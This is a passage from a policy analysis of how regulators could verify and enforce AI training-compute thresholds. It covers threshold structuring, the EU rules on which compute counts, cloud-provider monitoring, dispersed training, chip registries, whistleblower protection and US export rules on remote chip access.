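To repeat part of a run, an inspector needs the weights, code and training data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose repeating it in a "trusted cluster", a small computing centre that both sides secure. The inspector would supply and operate the chips, and the developer would control what information left the building, perhaps only a pass or a fail. Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order".

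Another possibility is confidential computing, in which security features in the chip let a program use encrypted data without revealing it to either side. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined to test a model for safety. But Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of the technology in 2024 alone.

Sensors reveal much less, but they can still expose confidential details. Rahman and Tajdari's counters show no weights, data or training settings, but other researchers have worked out a model's structure from the magnetic field around a chip. A developer could reasonably accept a slow meter on the building's main cable and still object to a fast sensor beside the chips. Baker and colleagues also warn that someone could build spying or sabotage functions into a monitoring device, so both sides would have to examine its design.

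European law already supports the simplest of these checks. The AI Office can request documentation of the compute figure, the training time, the model's design and its known or estimated energy consumption, so officials can compare the two estimates without entering a building. The office has no comparable power to install a meter at a data centre or repeat a training run, and about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe anyway.

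For now, meters and repeated runs depend on the developer's consent. A developer that reported honestly but whose figure looks doubtful may be glad to offer access if it settles the question quickly. Under an arms-control treaty, the other side can take a refusal as a sign of guilt, but a regulator can't fine a company for refusing an inspection that the law doesn't require. It can still ask for more documents.

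## What happens when a run is split up or kept just under the threshold?

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, and the rules made under it, required American banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. A customer could avoid the report by splitting a $27,000 deposit into three of $9,000, and in the early 1980s drug traffickers hired people to do this at many branches in a single day. Splitting an activity to keep each part under a reporting threshold is called structuring. A developer facing a compute threshold may be tempted to do the same by dividing a training run among several companies or sites, or to stop the run just short of the limit.

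### How structuring became an offence

Prosecutors at first had trouble charging the customers, since the duty to report fell on the bank and no single deposit triggered it. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to split transactions to evade the report. This applies even when the money was earned legally, as when a shopkeeper splits a week's takings to avoid the report.

To enforce this law, someone first has to notice that several small deposits belong together. A bank must add up cash transactions from the same business day if it knows that the same person is behind them. Since 1996, banks have also had to report suspected structuring involving $5,000 or more. A bank can't see what a customer deposits at other banks, so linking those deposits falls to the Treasury.

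Prosecutors also have to prove intent. Waldemar Ratzlaf, who owed a Nevada casino $160,000, went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for just under $10,000 each. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1994 because the jury had not been asked whether he knew that structuring was illegal. Congress changed the law the same year so that prosecutors no longer have to prove this, but they must still show that a customer knew of the bank's duty to report and meant to evade it.

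The tax authority, the IRS, could seize money on weaker evidence and without charging anyone. In 2013 it took about $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only restaurant in Iowa and regularly deposited less than $10,000. The government later dropped the case and returned the money. A business can have an innocent reason for keeping deposits small, such as an insurance policy that covers only $10,000 in cash. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined a sample of structuring cases and found that in about nine out of ten the money came from legal sources. Congress responded in 2019 by limiting these seizures to money that came from a crime or that the owner had split up to hide one.

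### What counts towards the total

The European duty differs from the American cash rule because it falls on the developer and applies to the finished model. A developer that trains one model in ten pieces at ten data centres must add up the compute and notify the Commission if the total exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Splitting the run doesn't remove the duty, though it may hide the evidence. The developer can lower the total only through the rules on which compute counts.

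Those rules are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. In general, a provider should count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities, and the guidelines give examples.

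| Computing used for | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training separate models whose weights the developer then merges | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
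| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Training a larger "parent" model from which this one learns | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training | No |

All operations count equally, whatever the number format, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers may shorten a run but does not reduce its total. The provider should estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider has to keep tracking the total while it develops the model. In a notification, the provider gives the total to two significant figures and explains the calculation.

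### Where the rules leave room

Exceptions for synthetic data can determine whether a developer must notify. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model. It first had another model, with 200 billion parameters, write 10 trillion tokens of training text, and kept the best tenth. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so writing all the text took 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.2 × 10^25, and the developer must notify.

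If the text is publicly accessible, the compute used to generate it no longer counts, and the total falls to 8 × 10^24. The Commission makes this exception because public synthetic text may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. That reason makes sense for a developer that found the text online, but not for one that generated it. The developer might also describe the rejected nine-tenths as a failed experiment rather than as discarded samples, which would bring the total to 8.4 × 10^24, again below the threshold. An official could determine which description was correct only by looking at how the developer had planned the work.

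The exception for parent models may be larger. A developer can train a very large model, keep it in-house and use it to teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation. The compute used to generate the parent's text for the smaller model counts towards the smaller model's total if the text is private, but the compute used to train the parent does not. Whether the developer must report the parent separately depends on whether it has placed the parent on the market. The European Commission says a model used internally can count as placed on the market if the internal process is essential to a product offered to others. Teaching the model that customers use might qualify, but the Commission's guidelines don't discuss this case.

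It is also unclear whether training after release counts toward the threshold. The Act's preamble refers to computing meant to improve a model "prior to deployment", while the Commission's guidelines treat everything the provider later does to the model as part of the same model's life. Under these guidelines, a model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP crosses the threshold if its provider uses another 2 × 10^24 to improve it, but a provider could cite the preamble to argue otherwise.

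Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of this kind gives developers an incentive to choose designs that comply on paper while defeating the purpose of the count. They also note that no standard method exists for measuring compute across different designs. Such choices lower only the declared total, so the Commission can still designate a model individually.

A developer can also stop at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. This is legal, as the EU's notification duty has no equivalent of the American structuring offence. It is also harder to notice than structuring, because a bank clerk sees the customer who keeps depositing $9,500, while a developer below the threshold sends no notification. Too few models are near 10^25 FLOP for the statistical test that economists often use to detect manipulation in tax data, which looks for an unusual number of returns just below a threshold.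 The Commission also lacks the data for such a test. The permitted 30 per cent error makes detection harder still, because a developer could honestly estimate 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the true total is 1.17 × 10^25.

### When a second company continues the training

Under a European Commission rule of thumb, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The Commission set the limit so that companies making smaller changes would not take on a provider's duties. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 37 days on 10,000 H100-equivalents. If the original model carries systemic risk, the new provider must notify the Commission of the modified one. The Commission made the limit relative because the same amount of extra training data takes more compute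 on a larger model. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the limit.

A company that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it instead uses a third of 10^25 FLOP if that model carries systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. The Commission starts to regard a model as general-purpose at 10^23 FLOP.

The rule leaves a gap just above the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an unrelated company adds 2.5 × 10^24, or 28 per cent of the original compute, bringing the total to 1.15 × 10^25. On a plain reading, neither has to notify, because the first company's own model never reached the threshold and the second company did too little to become a provider. A single company that did all the training would have had to notify. The gap is narrow, because a single modification below one third of the original compute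 can bring the total to at most 1.33 × 10^25, and the Commission calls the one-third figure only indicative.

Work that a second company does on behalf of the first counts as the first company's own. An official applying this rule to two companies that had arranged a split would need records linking them and evidence that one was acting for the other. A European offence of structuring would face the same problem, because companies routinely adapt each other's models for ordinary commercial reasons.

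### Dividing a run among cloud providers

A developer that rents its chips leaves records with the cloud companies, but if it splits a run among them, each company holds only part of the evidence. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares this to splitting bank deposits. It considers runs done in stages, runs done in parallel under several accounts, and training disguised as other work.

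This method depends on fewer than ten companies being able to host the largest runs. Each company would know its customers, record the chips, time and network traffic of every job, and share reports on large jobs with the others or with an authority. They already collect most of this information but share little of it.

The method first sorts jobs by three measurements: total operations, operations per second and the speed of the links between machines. It classifies a job as training if it is above the limit on all three, "potentially training" if it is above the limit on one or two, and not training if it is below all three. For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 on the operations in a single job, so that the pieces of a divided run still exceed it.

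The second step adds up each customer's suspicious jobs. Jobs that follow one another count together, and so do simultaneous jobs that exchange more than a set amount of data. If their combined operations or combined speed exceeds a limit, someone inspects the customer. Seferis and Fist would set the speed limit so low that a run staying beneath it would take at least three years, by which time the model would be out of date.

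Seferis and Fist argue that disguise won't defeat this method, because a developer can add fake activity to a job but can't remove the operations that training requires. The argument is sound for total operations, which a provider can estimate from the chips and hours it sells, but it rests on assumptions rather than experiments. They also acknowledge that the method would fail if the parts of a run could train almost independently and exchange hardly any data, because nothing in the traffic would connect them. European law would still count all the parts once the developer merged them, but the authority would have to find them first.

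#### How many lawful customers would it flag?

Seferis and Fist prefer false alarms to missed runs, and expect the false alarms to be manageable because only a few companies can afford a frontier run. Whether they are manageable depends on the threshold. Spreading 10^26 FLOP over three years takes about 10^18 FLOP/s, or 2,600 H100-equivalents running continuously. Heim and Koessler estimate that such a run costs $70 million, so a customer computing at that speed would spend about $23 million a year on chips. For the European threshold, the figures fall to 260 H100-equivalents and $2.3 million a year. Many businesses and research institutes could spend that much on drug discovery or on answering customers' questions, and exceeding a single limit is enough for a job to be marked as potential training.

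An authority that can't inspect everyone has to choose how often to inspect, knowing that developers will respond to its choice. Game theorists call this an inspection game. If the authority never inspects, splitting is safe, and if it always does, nobody splits and the inspections are wasted. In the simplest version, where an inspection always reveals the truth, the two sides settle at

q = c / F and s = k / H

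where q is the share of flagged customers the authority inspects, s is the share who are really splitting a run, k is the cost of an inspection and H is the harm it prevents when it finds a split run. As before, c is what the developer saves and F is the fine, so the earlier figures again make q 1.7 per cent. If an inspection costs $1 million and prevents $50 million of harm, s is 2 per cent, so 49 out of 50 inspections are of innocent customers. Raising the fine lets the authority inspect less often but does not change s. To reduce splitting in this model, the authority needs cheaper inspections or a credible promise to inspect more often than its budget would suggest.

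Access to the records is a legal problem too. Erben and colleagues consider it unclear whether the AI Act gives authorities a right to cloud companies' data, and expect the companies to resist if sharing would breach their customers' confidentiality. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. According to *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, a court might treat a cloud company as the government's agent if the company had no reason of its own to monitor customers' data. Billing gives cloud companies a reason to record chip hours, but they have less reason to examine what a customer's program is doing.

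Still, totals can reveal structuring only if somebody collects figures for small jobs as well as large ones. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, a paper on export controls, recommends monitoring computing below the threshold partly for this reason. This kind of check would not cover developers that own their chips.

### Training on dispersed hardware

Newer training methods don't need all the chips in one place. Separate groups of chips each train a copy of the model and combine their results less often than in a normal run, so ordinary internet connections may be enough. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models what a well-funded developer could achieve this way if every site had to stay below 16 H100-equivalents and the run could take no more than two years.

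In the simulation, the hardware for a dispersed run costs about $31 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $3.8 billion at 10^26. The cost rises more than a hundredfold for ten times the compute because combining the work of many small sites becomes less efficient as the run grows. At the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, dispersed hardware costs about three times as much as a single cluster. The extra cost of about $20 million would cancel out everything the hypothetical company in the deterrence illustration saved by not reporting, unless it could resell or reuse the chips.

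These figures are extrapolations far beyond the largest published run of this kind. Rahman checked the simulator against Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet, and had to raise the assumed data compression almost tenfold because that project did better than expected. Rahman describes the extrapolations as mostly pessimistic about what an evader could do. But the costs cover only hardware, and the developer would also have to rent and maintain the sites and keep everyone involved quiet.

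Dispersed training also produces weaker models. The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Small sites also lack the memory for a model of the best size, so the developer has to train a smaller one for longer than is ideal. Rahman estimates that the dispersed run of 10^25 FLOP would produce a model about as good as one trained in a single cluster with 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP. For a dispersed run of 10^26 FLOP, the equivalent is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

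This makes dispersal a poor way to evade the existing laws. A developer can train a model in one place with 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP without notifying the EU, and with 2.1 × 10^25 without reaching the Californian and New York thresholds. If it dispersed the run, it would be paying extra to hide a model no better than one it could train openly without a report. Rahman chose the cheapest way to reach each total, so a developer that aimed for quality instead might do somewhat better. But no law now requires the owner of a small cluster to register it, so a developer has little reason to split its hardware into such small clusters.

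Splitting up a run is a much greater threat to a treaty with a low limit than to one with a high limit. In the simulation, the hardware for 10^24 FLOP costs only $1.6 million, and splitting up a run of that size reduces quality slightly.

### Registers, memory limits and inspections

A chip registry that recorded every new chip and every resale would let the authority add up each owner's chips across all locations, much as linked bank records do for cash. A company with 5,000 chips spread across 300 addresses would still be listed as the owner of all 5,000.

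The registry would have to be very accurate. The 3,200 or so H100-equivalents needed for a 90-day run at the European threshold are less than 0.02 per cent of the world's 20.2 million. If one in a thousand of the world's chips were unaccounted for, they would be enough for six such runs. Most of the missing chips would probably be broken, scrapped or wrongly recorded, and their owners would have to explain every one. Lawful owners would also have to report sales, repairs and disposals, and would want assurance that competitors couldn't see how much capacity they had.

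Scher and co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a treaty that would register clusters rather than chips. MIRI wants to halt the development of superhuman AI until it can be done safely. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require the registration and monitoring of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, the equivalent of two ordinary servers. At the working rate used earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP and fifty to reach 10^25, so no unregistered cluster could do much alone.

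The proposal's weakness is that many unregistered clusters might train a large model together. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that the plan didn't adequately address this threat. Rahman, who also works at MIRI, would add a limit on the total memory of a cluster's chips. A limit on speed alone lets an owner collect slower chips with plenty of memory, and memory determines how large a model a site can hold. With less memory, a developer would have to train smaller models or split each one across several sites, and both waste compute.

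Registration at this level would reach far beyond AI developers. The threshold is about 6,000 times lower than the one in the 2023 US executive order. If 5 per cent of the world's leading AI chips were in small clusters averaging 100 H100-equivalents each, their owners would have to register about 10,000 clusters. Many of these owners would be universities, hospitals and engineering companies that have never trained a large language model. A memory limit would especially burden anyone who runs a large model privately. The weights of the largest Llama 3.1 model take up 810 gigabytes in 16-bit format, more than a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips can hold. A hospital that ran the model on its own machines to protect patients' records might therefore have to register for that reason alone.

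These burdens are out of proportion to the gain for a law that only requires notification above 10^25 FLOP, though they might be justified under a treaty whose parties believed that one illegal run could be catastrophic. A higher registration threshold, perhaps 1,000 H100-equivalents, would exempt most lawful users but would still let a patient developer reach 10^25 FLOP on one unregistered cluster in about 290 days.

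Inspections could catch some of what registers miss, and splitting a run across more sites raises the chance that inspectors will visit one of them. Suppose a country has 100,000 small computing sites and inspectors visit 1,000 of them at random. If a hidden run uses 50 sites, the inspectors have a 39 per cent chance of visiting at least one. If it uses 500, the chance is over 99 per cent. Even with 500 sites, only about five of the 1,000 visits would be to sites used in the run, and the rest would interrupt people who had done nothing wrong.

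The inspectors would also have to recognise a site that holds a small part of a large run. It may look much like a laboratory training a modest model of its own, and Rahman doubts that a regulator could always prove its connection to the other sites. The regulator would need network records, purchase invoices or evidence of shared staff to do so.

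## Who else knows about the run, and will they report it?

People who already know about a divided run hold the invoices, network records and staff lists that would connect its parts. Tax authorities have long used third-party reporting, in which someone other than the regulated party supplies information. They require employers, banks and pension funds to report what they pay each person, then compare those figures with the person's own tax return. None of the laws on training compute requires the companies that supply or host a run to report it, so an authority has to rely mostly on volunteers.

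### Income that someone else reports

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, measured how much difference third-party reporting makes in Denmark. The tax authority took a representative sample of over 40,000 income tax filers, thoroughly audited a random half, and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

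The auditors found almost no evasion on income that an employer, bank or other third party had reported, but a great deal on income that only the taxpayer reported. The audits and letters led people to declare more self-reported income but had no effect on third-party-reported income, where there was little left to declare. This suggests that honesty isn't the main reason Danes pay their taxes, because honest taxpayers would declare both kinds of income equally well.

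The gap is similar in the United States, where the Internal Revenue Service estimated in 2012 that people evaded tax on 56 per cent of income with little or no third-party reporting, and on less than 5 per cent of income with substantial reporting. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2015), in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?*, cite these figures as evidence that enforcement works where third parties report income but is weak elsewhere.

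Third-party reporting works because a successful lie requires two matching false reports. An employee who understates a salary needs the employer to understate it too, since a discrepancy can trigger an audit. Under a value-added tax, the seller gains by understating the sale and the buyer gains by overstating the purchase, so the two want opposite lies. In Chile, the threat of an audit had much less effect on transactions that both sides reported, which suggests that firms were already declaring them fairly honestly.

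The method has limits when others can see only part of the calculation. Research from Ecuador, which Kleven, Kreiner and Saez also cite, found that taxpayers can offset a figure the authority knows by adjusting one it can't easily check, such as their costs. Similarly, if a cloud company reported how many chip-hours it had sold a developer, the developer could no longer understate that number, but it could attribute more of the hours to failed experiments or serving customers, neither of which counts towards the European threshold.

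### Why a large firm struggles to keep a secret

An employer and its staff could still agree to report lower wages and share the tax they save. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez begin with a firm whose employees can all promise never to tell the authority, and where nobody pays any tax as a result. In real firms, someone may quarrel with the employer, a new recruit may object, or an employee may reveal the true accounts by mistake. A large firm also needs accurate records to run its business, and many people use them, so a single informant can lead an auditor to proof.

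Suppose N people know about a violation and each has a probability q of revealing it, whatever the others do. The probability that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

If 500 people know about the run and each independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it, the probability that at least one will report it is about 92 per cent. It falls to 39 per cent with 100 people and to 5 per cent with ten.

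Evading tax pays only if

[1 − (1 − q)^N] × (1 + θ) < 1

where θ is the fine as a multiple of the evaded tax. With q at 0.5 per cent and a fine equal to the tax, a firm with 139 or more employees does better to pay. If the fine is only a fifth of the tax, it takes 358 employees. This is how Kleven, Kreiner and Saez explain why low fines and few audits are enough to make large firms comply. Their data show that compliance rises with firm size, both between countries and within them, although large firms also differ from small ones in other ways, such as how well they keep accounts.

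The same probability can replace p in the deterrence condition. The invented company from that illustration saved $20 million by not reporting a model. If q were again 0.5 per cent and every disclosure led to a fine, four people who knew would be enough to deter the company if it expected the maximum fine of $1.2 billion. It would take 37 people if the company expected a fine of $120 million, and 358 if it expected $24 million. But nobody has measured q for AI developers, and several features of these companies could make q very low or make the formula misleading.

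### Why the secret might still hold

The chance of a report depends on how many people know about the violation, and this may be far fewer than worked on the model. Hundreds of engineers may know that a run took place, and many could work out its size. But the violation is the failure to notify the Commission, and perhaps only a few lawyers and executives know about that. Similarly, in a version of Kleven, Kreiner and Saez's model where only those directly involved know about the cheating, the firm confines it to a few highly paid people. They suggest that this is why large companies that evade tax tend to use illegal shelters, which only a few accountants understand, and rarely falsify ordinary wages.

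An authority can help more people spot an unreported run by publishing what it has received. Article 52 of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. An engineer who knows that a model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP could check whether it is listed. New York's public list of registered companies allows a similar check, though it doesn't name models.

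The formula also assumes that people decide independently, but colleagues influence one another. Suppose that at half of all companies the staff trust their managers and never speak, while at the other half each person has a 1 per cent chance of speaking. The average chance per person is still 0.5 per cent, but the chance of a disclosure at a randomly chosen company where 500 people know drops from 92 to about 50 per cent. Colleagues can also encourage one another to speak. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns.

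People who speak out can also lose a lot of money. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although this put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

Kleven, Kreiner and Saez assume that firms can't enforce a promise of silence because, unlike organised crime, they have no way to retaliate severely. This assumption is less convincing for a company that can threaten to cancel shares worth several years' salary. That threat probably matters more to an employee than any gain from the company's savings, since someone who owned a ten-thousandth of the company in the illustration would gain only about $2,000 from the $20 million it saved.

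### Who can see a run, and what reporting would cost them

Several outside companies also know something about a large run, though most of them see only the hardware.

| Who knows | What they can see | What they could lose by reporting |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | Parameters, tokens, chip logs and, for a few, whether anyone notified the authority | Job, equity, future work in a small industry |
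| Cloud provider | Chips, hours, network traffic and the paying customer | A major customer and, for some, the value of their own stake in it |
| Chip seller | Number of chips, buyer and delivery address | Future orders |
| Data-centre landlord | The tenant, its power capacity and its cooling | Rent from a large tenant |
| Electricity company | The site's load over time | Little income if the site can't switch supplier, but possible claims for breach of confidence |

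A cloud provider knows more about a training run than other outsiders do, because it can estimate total operations from the chips and hours it sells. It also has a lot of business to lose by reporting. An electricity company could report with little commercial risk, because a data centre can't easily move to another grid, but the company's records don't show what the chips were computing. A law that required cloud providers to report would therefore add more information than one aimed at electricity companies, which mainly know about sites that satellites can already find.

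A chip seller usually doesn't know what happens to its chips after delivery, and asking may lose it a customer. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, was a major Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites reporting in *The New York Times* that Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said that the department had followed proper procedure. The case shows why an authority shouldn't expect sellers to volunteer suspicions about their best customers, though it doesn't show that Nvidia knew of any smuggling. Nvidia has since announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

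### Where an insider can report

In the EU, people with a professional connection to a provider can use the AI Office's whistleblower tool. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a secure inbox that accepts reports in any EU language and lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who sent the report. The tool covers providers of general-purpose models, so an employee could use it to report that their employer failed to submit a required notification.

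The office's other channels are less suitable. Its general complaints tool excludes the duties of model providers and requires complainants to identify themselves. A separate channel is for companies that build products on another company's model, and it isn't anonymous either. According to Help Net Security, it covers Articles 53 to 55, but the duty to notify is in Article 52. A company could still complain about the safety duties in Article 55, which a provider hiding its model would probably be neglecting too.

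Anonymity protects an informant best when many people could have sent the report. If only ten employees knew that the company had not notified the Commission, managers may use details in the first official letter to guess who reported it. The informant then needs legal protection against dismissal. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower directive to reports of infringements. But most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States, and an engineer there would probably have to rely on American employment law.

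California's SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who disclose a catastrophic risk or a violation of the Act. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), employees can sue on their own behalf and ask a court for an immediate order against the company. Developers must also tell these employees about their rights.

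The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs the cluster and knows how many chip-hours a model took may not qualify. Sayidali and colleagues object that California protects safety disclosures only when the risk is catastrophic. More basically for reports about compute, the Act doesn't require notice of a training run, so an employee who reveals an undeclared run hasn't necessarily revealed a violation.

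#### The federal bills

Congress has been considering broader protection since May 2025, when Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a breach of federal AI law, a security weakness or a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. Sayidali and colleagues consider the protection for reporting dangers the bill's main strength, because many serious risks from AI are not yet illegal. The bill would also stop companies from forcing whistleblower disputes into private arbitration.

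The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 organisations that back the bill, but it has not become law. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026. In late September Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports that a draft federal framework from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte also contains whistleblower protections. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

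Even if Grassley's bill passed, it would do little to protect an employee who disclosed an unreported training run. President Trump revoked the only federal instruction to report such runs, so the employee would need to argue that the model was dangerous. An employee who knew only that the run had exceeded 10^26 FLOP would have a weak case.

Laws against retaliation also help employees only after the company has retaliated, and the employee usually has to show why the company acted. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said her objections played no part in the dismissal. Neither outsiders nor colleagues deciding whether to speak up can tell whether that is true.

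### Would rewards bring more people forward?

Protections are meant to leave informants no worse off, and rewards can compensate them for the risks that remain. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Its rules also forbid agreements that stop employees from contacting it. In large cases, the American tax authority pays informants 15 to 30 per cent of what it recovers.

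In theory, even a small share can break up a large conspiracy. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez show that if an informant receives a share δ of the money recovered, evasion can survive only if

N ≤ 1/δ.

Each participant will keep quiet only if their share of the gains from evasion is at least as large as the reward for reporting it, and the shares can't add up to more than the total gain. With a 15 per cent reward, at most six people can keep the secret. This limit leaves out the cost to an informant of losing a job or falling out with colleagues, and Kleven, Kreiner and Saez acknowledge that these costs would let larger groups stay silent.

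The financial cost of reporting could deter employees of AI developers. Suppose an employee has $2 million in equity and a 50 per cent chance of losing it after reporting, for an expected loss of $1 million. If a tip has a 20 per cent chance of leading to a fine and the reward is 10 per cent of that fine, the expected reward is 2 per cent of the fine. The fine would have to exceed $50 million for the expected reward to exceed the expected loss. A $1 million fine in California would give an expected reward of only $20,000. European fines are large enough for rewards to outweigh such a loss, but the AI Act offers no rewards, and neither does Grassley's bill.

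American fraud cases provide some evidence that money encourages people to report. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied alleged frauds at large companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 41 per cent of the cases in healthcare, but only 14 per cent in other industries. In healthcare, the government pays many of the bills, so an employee who reveals a fraud can often sue on its behalf under the False Claims Act and keep part of the money. The comparison isn't an experiment, and healthcare workers may also see fraud more easily or feel more strongly about it. Still, the gap is large and in the direction one would expect if rewards worked. The Act would rarely apply to a missing compute notification, because the government has usually not lost any money.

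Critics of rewards worry about false or trivial tips, and about employees who bypass their own company's reporting channels. An informant paid only after a successful case earns nothing from a false tip, unlike an inspector who can collect a commission by framing a company. But officials still have to read every report, and the AI Office has a small staff. Rewards linked to the size of the fine also give employees a reason to delay reporting, since European fines depend partly on how long an infringement has lasted. An authority could reduce this incentive by paying less to employees who had known about the infringement for a long time, though it would then have to establish when they found out.

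### Requiring cloud companies to identify their customers

The United States came close to a form of third-party reporting for training runs in January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a Commerce Department proposal, would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who used their services to train large AI models that could help with malicious cyber activity. JD Supra's *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024) explains that the identification duties also covered foreign resellers, which could otherwise have hidden the real customer.

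Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and no final rule seems to have followed. In March 2025, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, listed the proposal as not finalised. Digital Policy Alert, another tracker, lists no step after the consultation closed. The requirement to identify customers came from an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, while the requirement to report training runs came from a Biden order that Trump later revoked. The department could therefore still finalise the identification requirement alone. Even the full proposal would not have covered an American developer renting chips in the United States.

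#### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The department has since returned to cloud customers, this time over Chinese companies' access to advanced chips. American rules stopped these companies from buying the most advanced chips, but many rented them in other countries, and data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere in the region grew to serve them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). On 16 November 2026 the department released an interim final rule against this practice. The rule was due to take effect when published, which was expected on 19 November, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

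Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries. The limit equals about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the working rate used earlier, 750 chips would take almost 13 months to reach 10^25 FLOP. A data centre that screens for customers of this size would notice anyone renting the 3,200 chips needed for a 90-day run.

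The rule deals with the commercial conflict by giving data centres a reason to share information. Suppliers have to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that suppliers must presume a violation if the data centre refuses to provide enough information. A data centre that protects a customer's secrets could therefore lose its supply of chips. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the checks also cover companies for which the direct customer trains models. That would make it harder to rent through an intermediary.

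However, the rule concerns who a customer is and where its parent company is based, not how large a model it is training. It doesn't create a register of training runs or require anyone to send the information to the AI Office. The rule may not survive in full. WilmerHale notes that the bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside its export rules. The bureau had also supported a bill to give it this power, the Remote Access Security Act, but Congress has not passed it.

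Part of the rule resembles the matching of records that makes value-added tax enforceable. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to five countries, including Malaysia. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt only if suppliers report each month which chips they sent, how many and to whom. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. If the two governments shared these records, an official could compare a seller's reported shipments with a data centre's reported imports and learn which sites to ask about the models trained there.
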